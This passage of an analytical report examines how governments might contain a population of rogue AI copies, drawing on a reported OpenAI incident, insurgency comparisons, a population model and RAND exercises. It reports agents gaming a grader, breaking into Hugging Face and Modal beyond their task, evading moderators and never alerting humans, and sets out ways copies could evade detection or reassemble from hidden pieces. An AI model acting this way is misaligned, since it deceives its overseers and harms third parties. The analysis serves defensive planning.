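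This limits the comparison with insurgents, who expect the state to pursue them and prepare for it. The agents OpenAI shut down were making little effort to avoid shutdown and had no reason to outlast their test. OpenAI's success is therefore weak evidence of how long a population that was trying to survive would have lasted.

However, the agents' aims also changed as they worked together. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own problems and began collecting access and credentials for the group, which would be useful for almost any goal, including survival. In *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2026) worries that this kind of communication makes it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals.

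The agents' loyalty to one another is also a bad sign for containing a rogue AI population. Iraqi tribesmen who knew the Islamic State's members helped to defeat it, and one informer can ruin a human conspiracy. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one. Some agents saw no way to report what was happening, so a simple reporting channel might have helped, although I would expect at least one of 1,200 people to have found a way without it.

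### Whether any copy ran elsewhere

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe a copy of either model running outside OpenAI. The agents did run programs on other companies' computers. On Hugging Face's servers, they installed a small program that collected commands and sent back results. They also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and relayed their internet traffic through it. But the models that chose the commands stayed on OpenAI's hardware. Without those models, the outside programs would have been much like the machines that Conficker's controllers abandoned.

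Hugging Face could therefore only expel the agents from its own systems, while OpenAI could stop them everywhere by ending the tests. The conclusion that no copy escaped rests mostly on OpenAI's own inquiry, because Wijk and colleagues' remit did not cover the extent of the security breach. I still think a hidden copy is unlikely, since stealing the weights and finding hardware to run them would not have helped the agents pass their test.

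A government facing a rogue AI population on strangers' computers would have none of the advantages OpenAI had as the model's owner. OpenAI needed no warrant or foreign cooperation, and it could withdraw the model without cutting off any customers. Even so, the response disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

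### Other incidents and the word "rogue"

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how agents the institute was testing in late July took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The agents had not escaped, since the institute had deliberately given them internet access. In another incident, agents thought to be OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on an old German-language programming wiki, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

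The wiki is a better example of agents adapting to attempts to remove them than the Hugging Face attack is. According to the programmer Simon Willison, when a moderator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Their activity stopped three days later, presumably because OpenAI had shut them down, apart from one more burst of edits in early July. Volunteers have since found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), so nobody yet knows how common this was.

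Commentators disagree about whether to call such agents "rogue". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a personal essay that AI agents had gone from simple cheating on tests to this kind of attack in about six months. She felt that this was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought the next step would be for agents to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they would probably be able to do so within another six months. They could then draw newer models into the operation and gradually gain control of the company's research.

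In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the word “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines but hides more important issues. He does not dismiss the incidents, and describes at length how agents impersonated people and broke into other companies' systems.

The evidence about motive supports Moody, because the agents were pursuing a test score and showed no sign of wanting to be free of OpenAI. But Cotra's argument doesn't require them to want freedom. Agents that work together on this scale to deceive a grader might also deceive their overseers if that helped them succeed at a task. I am less sure about her "more than half", since there is no agreed way to measure the distance to a takeover. To take over, the agents would still have to hide from people who were looking for them and keep pursuing a goal after their test ended.

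The second message board lasted 11 days before OpenAI responded to an alert, which shows that a large group of agents can go unnoticed inside an AI company. But once OpenAI investigated the alert, it connected the agents with Hugging Face in about a day. This fits METR's conclusion, reached before the incident, that agents could not hide a large operation from an active investigation.

These agents only partly meet this report's definition of rogue AI. They acted against OpenAI's wishes, and for long periods the people who could have stopped them did not know what they were doing, but OpenAI was always able to switch them off.

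## What the cases share and where a rogue AI would differ

Governments could not switch off the Islamic State, the cartels or LockBit the way OpenAI switched off its agents. The table lists the main causes of the outcomes in the human cases and describes how each would work for copies of a program.

| Cause | What the human record shows | What would hold for a rogue AI population | Who gains from the difference |
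|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement of losses | Cartels replaced arrested members; El Salvador's gangs could not keep up with mass arrests | Copying takes an hour or less, but every copy needs a suitable machine | Fugitive, unless machines are scarce |
| Visibility | Neighbours could identify gang members and insurgents; small cells left few traces | No neighbours, but logs, bills and network traffic | Unclear |
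| Resources | Groups found money, food and weapons in many places | Constant need for chips and electricity | Defender |
| Sanctuary | Insurgents with a willing host won far more often | Copies can cross borders in hours, and stored files can wait anywhere | Fugitive |
| Leadership | Losing a leader hurt young groups and those built around one person | Any copy could do the leader's work | Fugitive |
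| Betrayal from within | Informers and defectors broke many groups | No OpenAI agent alerted a human, but hired helpers might | Fugitive |
| Willingness to settle | Many groups gave up violence for a political deal | Neither side could easily check the other's promises | Neither |
| Defender's tools | Police and armies had long practice | Global tools are untested, but one discovery might expose every copy | Fugitive at first, perhaps defender later |

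More of these differences favor the rogue AI than the defender, but they are not equally important. Most of the AI's advantages are of little use to a copy that has no machine to run on.

### Copying and recruitment

A cartel that loses a gunman has to find someone willing to replace him, whereas a rogue AI population could make a fully trained copy in about an hour.

The speed at which a rogue AI can copy itself matters less than it seems, because each copy needs a suitable machine to run on, and those are scarce. When a cloud company closes a rogue AI's account, the population of copies loses a server, but the model survives as long as another copy or stored file does. Replacing the server takes as long as it takes to rent, buy or break into another suitable one. A defender would therefore learn more from counting the machines the population holds than the copies it has ever made.

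Suppose the copies rent all their machines and spend all their profits on renting more. If each copy earns 10 per cent more in a week than it costs to run, the population can grow by about 10 per cent a week. If rents rise or fraud pays less, so that each copy earns 5 per cent less than it costs, the population shrinks even if nobody shuts any copies down. Ordinary measures against fraud would therefore slow the growth of a rogue AI population too. An AI that steals computing time avoids this limit but has to find powerful, poorly protected machines.

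Deleting copies also can't remove a model that anyone can download. In some of the runs in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent found that the model it was supposed to copy was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead. Insurgencies have had no comparable public source of trained replacements. The public file is not itself a rogue AI, because someone or something would still have to start the downloaded model and set it on the same course. But open-weight models can't be eradicated in the strict sense of leaving nothing to restart from.

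AI agents can recruit other agents as well as copy themselves. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models rogue behaviour as an infection that passes between agents through the text they exchange, without changing their weights. An agent may go rogue by itself or after reading another's message, and it then spreads the behaviour until it recovers or someone contains it. Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many agents each one hands work to, which models are involved, and how fast agents recover or people contain them. Researchers have yet to measure these rates in a working cluster of agents. Recruitment would give a rogue AI the use of machines that other people are already paying for. It should be easier to reverse than the recruitment of a person, since an operator can end the agent's session and restart it without the text that made it go rogue.

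### Chips, electricity and places to hide

A rogue AI would need electricity and chips for as long as it ran, and only a few companies can make the chips. Gruetzemacher calls such needs "survival dependencies" and lists five: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. He thinks an advanced AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough to keep it running in one region.

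When the Sri Lankan navy sank the Tamil Tigers' arms ships, it showed how much a supply line can matter. But chips work for years, while shells run out in weeks, so stopping every illicit chip sale would limit the growth of a rogue AI population but leave its existing machines running. The AI needs electricity constantly, as insurgents need food, but cutting power to a district also cuts power to its hospitals. Cloud companies are the most useful point of control because they can close one account without harming other customers, provided somebody can tell them which account the AI is using.

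Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down data centres and networks works only if the AI depends on equipment the authorities can reach. A capable AI might have spread to home computers and other consumer devices. These can store pieces of a large model but run it very slowly, so they would be more useful for hiding than for getting much done.

A rogue AI's equivalent of a friendly border region would be a country whose government refuses to help contain it or whose companies don't ask questions. It could get there much faster than any guerrilla, since even the 10-terabyte model in the 2024 discussion would take less than three hours to transfer at one gigabyte a second. A hostile government might also shelter copies in the hope that they would hurt its rivals. This would be a serious setback, because insurgents who kept a state sponsor usually won. However, a government that arms foreign guerrillas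 can usually expect them to leave its own cities alone, and it would have less reason to expect that of an AI that breaks into computers everywhere. Even hostile governments therefore have some reason to cooperate.

The copies could also stay dormant on a disk without aging, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's remnant has to recruit to replace members who grow old or lose interest. A stored copy can't start itself, though. Gruetzemacher imagines a small program that monitors the news and, when governments seem to be relaxing their measures, reassembles the AI from pieces hidden on many devices. Defenders could search for this program more easily than for the pieces, because it has to keep running.

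### Finding the copies

Neighbours helped to expose insurgents in Iraq and gang members in El Salvador, but copies of a program have no human neighbours to notice them. None of the agents in the OpenAI incident alerted a human. That was one incident, mostly involving one model, and developers could train later models to report such activity. Until someone shows that this training works under pressure, governments should not count on copies to inform on each other.

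The police could find informers among the people who work for copies of a rogue AI. An AI would have to hire people to buy chips in shops, collect parcels or launder money, and the police could offer those people a reward for information.

Defenders might also run a captured copy of the AI as a double agent, controlling it while it talks to the other copies. The others would have trouble detecting it because it would be the same model. The copies could use secret keys to identify each other, but the captured copy might hold those too.

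Digital traces are the other substitute for neighbours. *Signals in the Noise* reports interviews with 14 specialists, including cybersecurity staff and human rights investigators, and lists 12 traces that a rogue AI might leave. It prioritises three kinds of evidence: conversations that users publish when an AI behaves strangely, mismatches between what an AI tells its operators and what it does, and signs of a system making unexpected connections or copying itself across servers. The third kind is the most relevant here. The paper rates this evidence highly valuable but hard to get, because most of it sits in the private records of cloud companies. It rates gathering it as highly feasible with legal access to those records.

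*Signals in the Noise* calls traffic to the companies that run advanced models the most reliable detection point now available, since only a few cloud companies handle most of it. Monitoring that traffic would catch a rogue AI that sends its questions to a commercial model, but would miss one like Palisade's copies, each of which ran the whole model on the machine it had taken over. A cloud company's billing records might still reveal such a copy, or the machine's owner might wonder why it has become so slow.

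Some signs that an account is run by an AI will not last. One agent posted to a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no human could do. Specialists pointed out that a later agent could hide this by posting only during office hours and pausing for lunch.

The same interviews give the fullest account of where comparisons with human opponents fail. Analysts usually start from what an opponent is likely to want. One specialist said that even for an unfamiliar Russian-backed hacking group, analysts can draw on decades of writing about Russia's aims, but they would have nothing comparable for a rogue AI, which the specialist likened to an alien invasion. Several interviewees discussed a case in which an agent tasked with getting its code accepted tried to damage the reputation of the reviewer who had rejected it. Another specialist thought the comparison with human opponents was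 still useful if analysts stated which assumptions they were dropping.

Attribution would also differ, because investigators of a human attack ask who did it, while here they would first have to ask whether odd activity came from a rogue AI, from criminals using an AI, or from a program working normally in unusual conditions. *Signals in the Noise* concludes that detection should focus on machines and actions more than on guesses about intentions, and that AI will have to do the first sorting because people are too slow.

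The "alien invasion" comparison probably goes too far for the most likely cases, because investigators would often know which company had built the AI and what task it had been doing, and might be able to test the model themselves. The lack of good monitoring is a more immediate problem. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies reacted to the summer's breakouts by locking their systems down, while the ability to detect a loss of control fell behind what AI can do.

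### One weakness in every copy

Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so exposing one cell of rogue AIs may help to expose the others. After OpenAI wiped its agents' first message board and restarted the tests, for example, new agents built another within about two days. The 2024 comment assumed that exposing one cell would not help to expose the others, which is plausible for human cells because people differ.

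If copies of a rogue AI make similar choices, defenders could use those choices as a signature, a pattern that identifies a copy wherever it runs. *Signals in the Noise* lists such a signature among its 12 traces and rates both its feasibility and its value as medium. Its examples include a preference for certain web domains or cloud companies and recurring quirks of language.

A government that had a rogue AI's weights could rehearse against an exact copy of its enemy, which no army has been able to do. It could run the model thousands of times in a sealed laboratory and record where the model tried to rent servers, how it named its accounts and what made it give up. The government could get the weights from the developer, a public download or a captured machine.

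The AI could do the same by studying its own habits and choosing at random where it had been predictable, or by training its copies to differ. A population might also contain several unrelated models. Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour either, since the copies of the University of Toronto's worm all used one model and still worked out a separate attack for each machine. If one copy discovered how the defenders had found another, it could warn the rest, though the defenders might see the warning. So a shared signature probably gives defenders a real advantage, but they could lose it at any time.

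### A model of a hunted population

A small model shows how much a signature could matter. Let N be the number of running copies. Each produces new copies at rate r a week, counting only copies that find a machine. Defenders remove each copy at rate cN/(N + K) a week. When the population is very large this is close to c, the defenders' best possible rate. When N equals K it is half of c, and for a small population it is lower still, because a few copies leave fewer traces to connect. The population therefore changes like this:

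dN/dt = rN − cN²/(N + K)

It stops changing when each copy's rate of growth equals its rate of removal, so r = cN/(N + K). Solving for N gives the stable size:

N* = rK/(c − r)

With r = 0.1, c = 0.3 and K = 100, the population settles at 50 copies. If it rises above 50, defenders find copies faster than new ones appear, and if it falls below 50 it grows back.

The model can also include a signature that lets defenders remove a further share e of the copies each week, however few are left. The stable size is then (r − e)K/(c − r + e), as long as e is smaller than r.

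| Growth rate r | Best removal rate c | Signature e | Stable number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.29 | 0.3 | 0 | 2,900 |
| 0.3 or more | 0.3 | 0 | None; it keeps growing |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 or more | 0 |

Doubling c cuts the population to 20 but can't eliminate it. With the original numbers, a single surviving copy would face a removal rate of about 0.3 per cent a week while copying itself at 10 per cent a week. In Kress and Szechtman's model of insurgency, a remnant also survives when information gets worse as the enemy shrinks, but it does so by recruiting people angered by misdirected strikes.

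Containment fails suddenly in this model. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.25 multiplies the population by ten, and raising it to 0.3 lets the population grow without limit. A government might see the population stay at a few hundred copies for years and conclude that its methods worked, even though they would have failed if the AI had become slightly better at finding machines.

A signature has the opposite effect. One that catches just 5 per cent of copies a week shrinks the population as much as doubling c does, and one that catches at least 10 per cent eventually eliminates it. The population would take almost two years to fall from 50 copies to one if e were 0.12, and about seven months if e were 0.2. The copies would have that long to notice the pattern and change it.

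All these numbers are invented, since nobody has measured r, c or K for a rogue AI. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues' estimate for Mexico's cartels amounts to an r of about 0.0025 a week. The Islamic State's r was roughly 0.02 during its fastest growth, from 2011 to 2014. An r of 0.1 is high for a human group, but low for software that can copy itself in an hour if it finds enough machines. The model also leaves out stored files, from which the AI could restart even after its population fell to zero. It assumes an unlimited supply of machines, although in reality a limited supply would slow a growing population even if the defenders did nothing. It also treats r as fixed, although the copies might become more capable.

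### What responders have

In 2025 RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials and the others were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers for two hours. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

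The participants wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if they blamed China for the attack, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if they blamed an AI. They could hardly do both, but Smith and colleagues also recorded measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

Participants then found that they lacked most of the tools they wanted. They had no list of what to unplug first and no good way of shutting down only the dangerous machines. They also wanted ways to counterattack, communications the AI could not have tampered with, and a back channel to China. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. However, that conclusion followed largely from the scenario, in which the AI had already spread around the world. The exercises are better evidence of how unprepared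 the American government was in 2025 than of how such a conflict would end.

Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, later examined three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. The RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), assumes an AI that threatens humanity and can survive without human help, a much stronger opponent than the one in the 2024 comment.

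The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless, metal-clad building cuts it to a tenth of its strength. Many data centres might therefore survive while the power grid did not. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

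Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably wouldn't work for long. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all the root servers were switched off, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the addresses it needed. Stopping the main network companies from directing traffic would do more, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Physically cutting the connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, and would still leave satellites and private lines. Even a successful shutdown would leave the copies of the AI running where they were, and people would have to find them without the internet.

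Vermeer's third option is to release another AI. "Digital vermin" would spread through the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. To keep up, it might need as much independence as its target, and its makers could then lose control of it too. But it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two measures, but highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on making plans with other countries in advance.

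He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a single data centre. These would matter most against a weaker population, and they resemble the raids and server seizures that have worked against people. His pessimism therefore applies to the worst case, and we can infer little from it about a few hundred copies on rented machines.

Gruetzemacher's framework covers more of this range. Its mildest class of measures affects at most one data centre and includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next lets governments shut down groups of data centres and parts of the network. Only the highest class extends to power and factories. He recommends automatic cut-outs, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls, for accidents such as many AI systems setting each other off. If an AI resists, he wants officials to escalate step by step.

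He also sorts hostile AIs by capability and by how deeply they have embedded themselves. A "nuisance rogue" ranks low on both. An "ARA swarm" (short for autonomous replication and adaptation) consists of many modestly capable agents, spread over cloud servers and home devices, that are hard to eradicate because there are so many and they adapt. This type most resembles an insurgency, and the human record is most useful for judging it. The record is of little help with his worst case, an AI that is both highly capable and deeply embedded.

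Players in another exercise, in Washington, faced a more capable AI. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account, describes how they shut down AI around the world, even unplugging the servers. This took them a few months, and by then a superintelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed that they had lost. Their verdict is an informed opinion rather than a test result, because it rests on what they assumed a superintelligence could do from there. But it shows that people who expect an AI to be much cleverer than they are would take little reassurance from reducing it to a small remnant.

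### Deterrence and bargaining

States have often ended conflicts through politics, without finding every opponent. This can work because fighters get tired, have families and may hope to gain something through elections. Copies of a rogue AI wouldn't get tired, and it is unclear what they would accept instead of their goal.

Threats work only on an opponent that expects to be caught. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* lists unreliable attribution as one way deterrence could fail, and the RAND participants faced that problem for the first half of their exercise. The threat must also be to something the AI cares about. Some of OpenAI's agents risked crashing their own runs to help others pass the test, so threatening to delete them would have achieved little, but threatening to cancel the test might have stopped them.

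Gruetzemacher suggests a form of deterrence that could work even if the AI does not fear for itself. If people had stored food and medicine and could run essential services by hand, they could survive switching off infrastructure, and an AI considering a takeover would have more reason to expect failure. Any AI that plans ahead would have to account for this, whatever its goal. These preparations would not deter an AI whose only goal was to keep running unnoticed.

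A government can bargain with a rogue AI only if the two can communicate. The AI in the RAND exercises never communicated, and participants wanted experts who could work out its motives and how to reach it. If a rogue AI did answer, a government could offer to store its weights instead of deleting them, or to let it run under supervision on a limited number of chips. In return, the AI could reveal where its copies were and shut them down.

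Neither side would have much reason to trust the other. The next government might delete the stored weights. The AI could hide one copy of itself before surrendering the others. Inspectors can count rifles and fighters at a ceasefire, but they could not prove that no hidden copy existed. Human movements can split over peace deals, as when some FARC fighters rejected the 2016 agreement in Colombia and kept fighting. Copies of one model might be more likely to act together, whether in accepting a deal or breaking it.

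Deals could also make escape more attractive. If the first rogue AI obtained protected computing time by escaping, later models could learn of it and try the same, much as ransom payments encourage further kidnappings. But refusing every deal takes away one of the AI's reasons for restraint.

A narrower offer might avoid some of these problems. A government could promise to preserve any copy that reported others, which would give it the informers it otherwise lacks. A dishonest copy might reveal a few machines to protect the rest, so the government could not treat its list as complete. But it could check each machine on the list, and each one it found would be a loss to the population of rogue copies.

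## Whether a contained rogue AI would stay weak

If governments held a rogue AI population to a few hundred copies for years, the AI could still become more capable. The remnant of a human insurgency usually poses a fairly constant threat if its size stays the same, because its fighters have much the same guns and bombs from one year to the next. Aum Shinrikyo needed only about a dozen people to carry out its sarin attacks, so a cap on the number of copies gives little protection if their abilities keep rising.

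### Ngo and Segerie on falling behind

Richard Ngo argued in his 2024 reply to Segerie that escaped AIs would fall behind. They would live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort evading the people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improved their models, with far less compute. If they became rich enough to buy a lot of compute, they would also have to fool the police. Ngo accepted that superintelligent AIs could do all this. Among AIs of about human ability, he worried more about those that had not escaped, because companies would be giving millions of them sensitive work, including AI research.

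The companies' compute has grown greatly since then. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A rogue AI population with $10 million a year to spend would have about one four-thousandth of Anthropic's current budget for compute and infrastructure.

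Segerie also expected the first escaped AIs to be weak, perhaps quite stupid, and thought their numbers would probably level off. But if an AI could pay for its own chips and adapt to people's efforts to stop it, it would only have to survive in one place to spread again. He gave a 60 per cent chance that such an AI would start a gradual, irreversible loss of control. His main reason was natural selection. The copies best at surviving would leave the most descendants, so the population would get better at hiding and resisting shutdown, and copies that valued their own survival would outlast the others.

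Selection only works if copies differ in ways they can pass on, and exact copies of a model's weights don't differ. But copies could retrain themselves, or change the instructions, notes and tools they carry and pass on whatever worked. People became far more capable in much the same way, through culture, with little change to their brains. In the University of Toronto's worm experiment, some agents tried to edit a list of off-limits machines, though the researchers had made sure the edits would fail.

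It is less clear that selection would favour harmful copies. People hunting a rogue AI would find the conspicuous copies first, so the survivors might be those that stole a little computing time and did no other harm. Something like this happened with the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years the most common strains were milder, though still fatal to most infected rabbits. Selection would also mainly improve skills that help a copy survive from day to day, such as hacking and fraud. Being good at designing diseases wouldn't help a copy survive, so that ability would have to come from somewhere else.

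### Guarded chips and neglected machines

In 2026 a writer on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, updated Ngo's argument. The best models need expensive chips, and the companies that own those chips have good reason to guard them. If agents openly took over a data centre, its owner would probably switch it off, reset everything and restart. The agents could instead take 1 per cent of the chips and falsify the monitoring, but staying hidden would limit what they could do. Escaped agents that tried to earn money legally would have to compete with companies that buy chips in bulk and run better models.

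The writer also expected frontier models to make the internet much safer, because a weaker model should have little chance of breaking into a system that one frontier model has repeatedly attacked while another repaired it. The writer forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than about 1 per cent of the compute used for running AI models, and would never advance the frontier themselves.

One per cent is a lot, though. Anthropic is spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year, and 1 per cent of that is $400 million. If a machine with eight data-centre chips rents for $20 an hour, $400 million would pay for about 2,300 such machines for a year. So the forecast could come true and governments could still face a serious opponent.

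Several people objected that a rogue AI would steal its compute, while defenders have to pay for theirs. It would need to be good at breaking in, copying itself and hiding, but would not have to match frontier models at everything. One objector, who works in cyber security, estimated that at least two out of three companies could not hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks, even allowing for the fact that customers often call during or after an attack, and said hospitals were among the worst. Another said criminals could smuggle chips into a tunnel, connect power and a slow internet line, and sell computing time to rogue agents for cryptocurrency.

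The writer replied that owners who can make money by renting out their chips will notice when someone else is using them, so thieves will be left with small amounts of computing power that nobody cares about. That is plausible for data centres but less convincing for hospitals and small companies, which may run old systems for years because replacing them is expensive or risky.

Evidence on how quickly people are securing these systems is mixed. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Lambert (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026) describes "Black October", when a wave of newly disclosed serious software flaws strained the specialists who respond to attacks. He sees the strain partly as a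 sign that more people are working to patch the internet, but expects new disclosures to take a long time to level off. According to Uren (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026), the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already believe that nobody can keep strong hacking abilities out of malicious hands.

### Catching up by download

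Ngo's argument assumes that fugitive AIs would have to improve through their own research. They could instead download better open-weight models as developers publish them. Their lag behind the frontier would then depend mostly on how far open-weight models lag behind it.

Studies differ in how they measure the lag between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the two kinds of model on Epoch AI's own index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, AISI) consider only hacking. *How far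 behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best Chinese model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American model | 177 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
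| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A remnant would probably be further behind than this. AI companies can use unreleased models for defence, and the largest open-weight models need more chips than a remnant could easily hide. A remnant running on home computers would have to use smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. But an AI that escaped with a frontier model's weights would start with no lag, then fall behind as companies built better models.

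Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the lag into a difference in ability, using METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. By the same formula, a lag of seven months gives a ratio of about 2.4. Defenders with the better model would have a useful but not overwhelming advantage.

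Another problem for the rogue AI is that a newly downloaded model would not share its aims. The rogue AI could retrain the model or use it without revealing what the work was for, but either might go wrong, as human developers' attempts to control their models sometimes do. The OpenAI incident suggests this may not be much of an obstacle, since agents running on a second model continued the break-in that the first model's agents had started.

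If a remnant can solve this problem, its abilities will rise as long as developers keep publishing better models. The abilities of the best closed models later become available without safeguards, and AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the closed models. It found that the lag on hacking was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and had since shrunk.

### What falling costs would do for a small remnant

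A remnant also benefits when abilities that already exist become cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Suppose that some dangerous ability costs $10 million to run today:

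| Fall in cost per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $2 million | $400,000 |
| 10-fold | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 13-fold | About $770,000 | About $59,000 |

If an ability's cost falls 13-fold each year, a contained rogue AI with a budget of B could afford an ability that costs C today after ln(C/B)/ln 13 years. With $100,000, it could afford an ability that costs $10 million today in about 1.8 years.

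The same formula gives the delay from keeping the remnant small. Halving its budget delays the ability by ln 2/ln 13 years, or a little over three months. Cutting its budget by nine-tenths delays the ability by about 11 months, or about 17 months if costs fall only 5-fold a year. In the earlier model of a hunted population, governments had to double their best removal rate to cut the number of copies from 50 to 20. If each copy had the same budget, that reduction would delay the ability by about four months. Containment would still be worthwhile, since four months might be enough to fix a serious software flaw, but it would not stop the remnant from eventually gaining the ability.

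The example makes several simplifying assumptions, including that costs fall at a steady rate. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, where each answer is easy to check, and the cost of a long job in the real world may fall more slowly. Some of the drop in cost comes from newer chips, which a remnant on old machines would not have. The $10 million also covers only running the AI. If the plan needed a laboratory and ten trained biologists, those would cost about the same next year.

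Some direct evidence suggests that hacking is quickly getting cheaper too. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28. The cost fell less between another pair of models released four months apart, from $15.17 to $6.12. These figures are based on advertised prices.

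The biggest omission is that defenders get the same savings from falling AI costs. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. If a bank spends $40 million a year on defensive AI and a remnant spends $10 million on attacking it, a 13-fold fall in costs for both leaves the bank's four-to-one advantage unchanged.

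### Ability relative to the defenders

Whether that four-to-one advantage protects anyone depends on the kind of attack. In hacking, a remnant's ability relative to the defender's matters most, because a defender with a better model can find a flaw first and fix it. A remnant might therefore be far more capable than today's best hackers and still get into very little. But the fix only helps if it is installed on the vulnerable machines, and many machines exposed to Conficker never got the patch in time.

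Disease is different because a company's having a better model would not make a pathogen less deadly. If a remnant could help someone make a pathogen capable of killing millions, better models might help to detect the outbreak or design a vaccine, but making and distributing the vaccine would take longer. The first large trials of Covid-19 vaccines reported success about ten months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world had to wait much longer for doses. The remnant's absolute ability therefore matters a great deal here, and defenders could not rely on staying a few months ahead.

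This distinction explains part of the disagreement between Ngo and Segerie. Ngo's argument gives good reason to doubt that fugitive AIs would overtake the companies and win a general contest for power, but much less reason to doubt that they would eventually be able to kill millions, which they could do while still far behind the frontier.

### When the defenders switch off their own AI

A rogue AI can also become relatively stronger because the defenders become weaker. In the Washington exercise, the players' worldwide shutdown switched off the AIs that might have competed with the hidden superintelligence. The participant who described the exercise thought this contributed to the players' defeat. The players had behaved as if they had plenty of time to build better AIs that they understood and could control.

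The LessWrong writer made a similar exception to the optimistic forecast. If governments stopped companies from using frontier models, better models would no longer be securing the internet against rogue agents, which might even take over the economy. Both accounts suggest that a government should be careful about shutting down every AI system at once.

Keeping other AIs running doesn't guarantee success either. The participant in the exercise suspected that AIs limited to simple orders would lose to a superintelligence, so people might have to let their own AIs run the whole defence, at a speed no human could follow. That would give those AIs a great deal of power, and this arrangement might never end, because nobody could be sure that another rogue AI wasn't hiding.

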